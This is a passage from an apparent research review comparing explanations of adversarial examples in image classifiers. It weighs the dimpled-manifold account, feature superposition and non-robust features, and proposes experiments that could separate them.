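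Shamir and colleagues regard their account as complementary to that of Ilyas and colleagues, and link directions off the sheet to non-robust features. Researchers could still test the difference by splitting each perturbation into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it, then building one relabelled set from each kind of part, with equal budgets. If the dimples explain the accuracy, the perpendicular parts should teach a new classifier about as well as complete perturbations do. If Nakkiran's sketch is right, only the parts along the sheet should work. Failure of the perpendicular parts would be clearer evidence than success, because the compression used to estimate the sheet discards fine detail, some of which may be faint patterns that really do distinguish the classes.

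### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, and because these directions can't all be at right angles, activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features a little, so that their small effects on one target add up.

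They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units, and found that more superposition made the networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it, so they could not test whether it makes a real classifier vulnerable.

Gorton and Lewis did not train on relabelled images, but they offer an explanation of the 2019 result in one sentence of a table. They propose that attacks combine interfering parts of useful circuits. This explanation is incomplete because a circuit can be useful for something other than recognising the attack's target class. If an attack toward "cat" works by activating wheel and sky detectors, a new classifier might learn that wheels and sky indicate cats, and it would then misclassify clean photographs of trucks.

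Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, supply a formula that helps fill the gap. In their synthetic task, an input may contain evidence for several classes at once and none for others, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze all classes into fewer dimensions. To turn class $s$ into class $t$, the best attack changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

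$$v_i \cdot (v_t - v_s),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that stores class $i$. PGD finds nearly the same perturbation.

Seven classes can be stored in two dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle. If we average the attacks toward class $t$ over all source classes $s$, the parts that depend on $s$ cancel, and the evidence for each class changes in proportion to the cosine of its angle from $t$. The cosine is 1 for class $t$, 0.62 for its two neighbours, and −0.22 and −0.90 for the classes further round, so the evidence for the target class always increases the most. A new classifier that averages over random targets would learn this pattern for every label and classify clean inputs correctly.

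Superposition can explain success with random targets even when the data contain no intrinsically fragile pattern. In this task, a network with enough dimensions to keep all classes apart withstood all 1,000 attempted attacks, so the data are not the source of the vulnerability. The new classifier learns ordinary class evidence from the perturbations, which makes this another case of leakage. With deterministic targets, the much stronger evidence for the original class also predicts the new label, and superposition gives no general reason for a new network to rely on the faint pattern instead.

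The account explains transfer better than the dimpled manifold model does. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the inputs in the synthetic task were correlated. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced nearly identical arrangements. If arrangements differ, perturbations that fool one network would exploit its particular arrangement, and a new classifier would have little reason to find them useful.

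Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They also depart from the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in which the data and the perturbation budget determine whether a feature is robust. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class.

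The accounts may also describe different steps in the same causal process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves it with fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. The dropped features had caused more interference on average than those the networks kept. If this argument is right, we cannot use the reduced superposition in robust networks to determine which account is correct, because both predict it.

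Relabelled training on the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues could separate the two explanations. Researchers know exactly what its inputs contain, so they could build relabelled sets with random and deterministic targets and be certain that no hidden texture predicts the class. Random targets should work, according to the calculation above. If deterministic targets also worked, their success on photographs would no longer be good evidence for non-robust features in the data. If they failed in the synthetic task across a wide range of budgets and training settings, photographs would seem to contain something that interference alone does not provide.

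A second test would use real photographs and generate the perturbations with several classifiers that have similar accuracy but different amounts of overlap between their stored features. If the photographs and the perturbation budget alone determine which patterns are non-robust, a new network should reach about the same accuracy whichever classifier's perturbations it is trained on. If the overlap matters, the new network's accuracy should vary with it. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.
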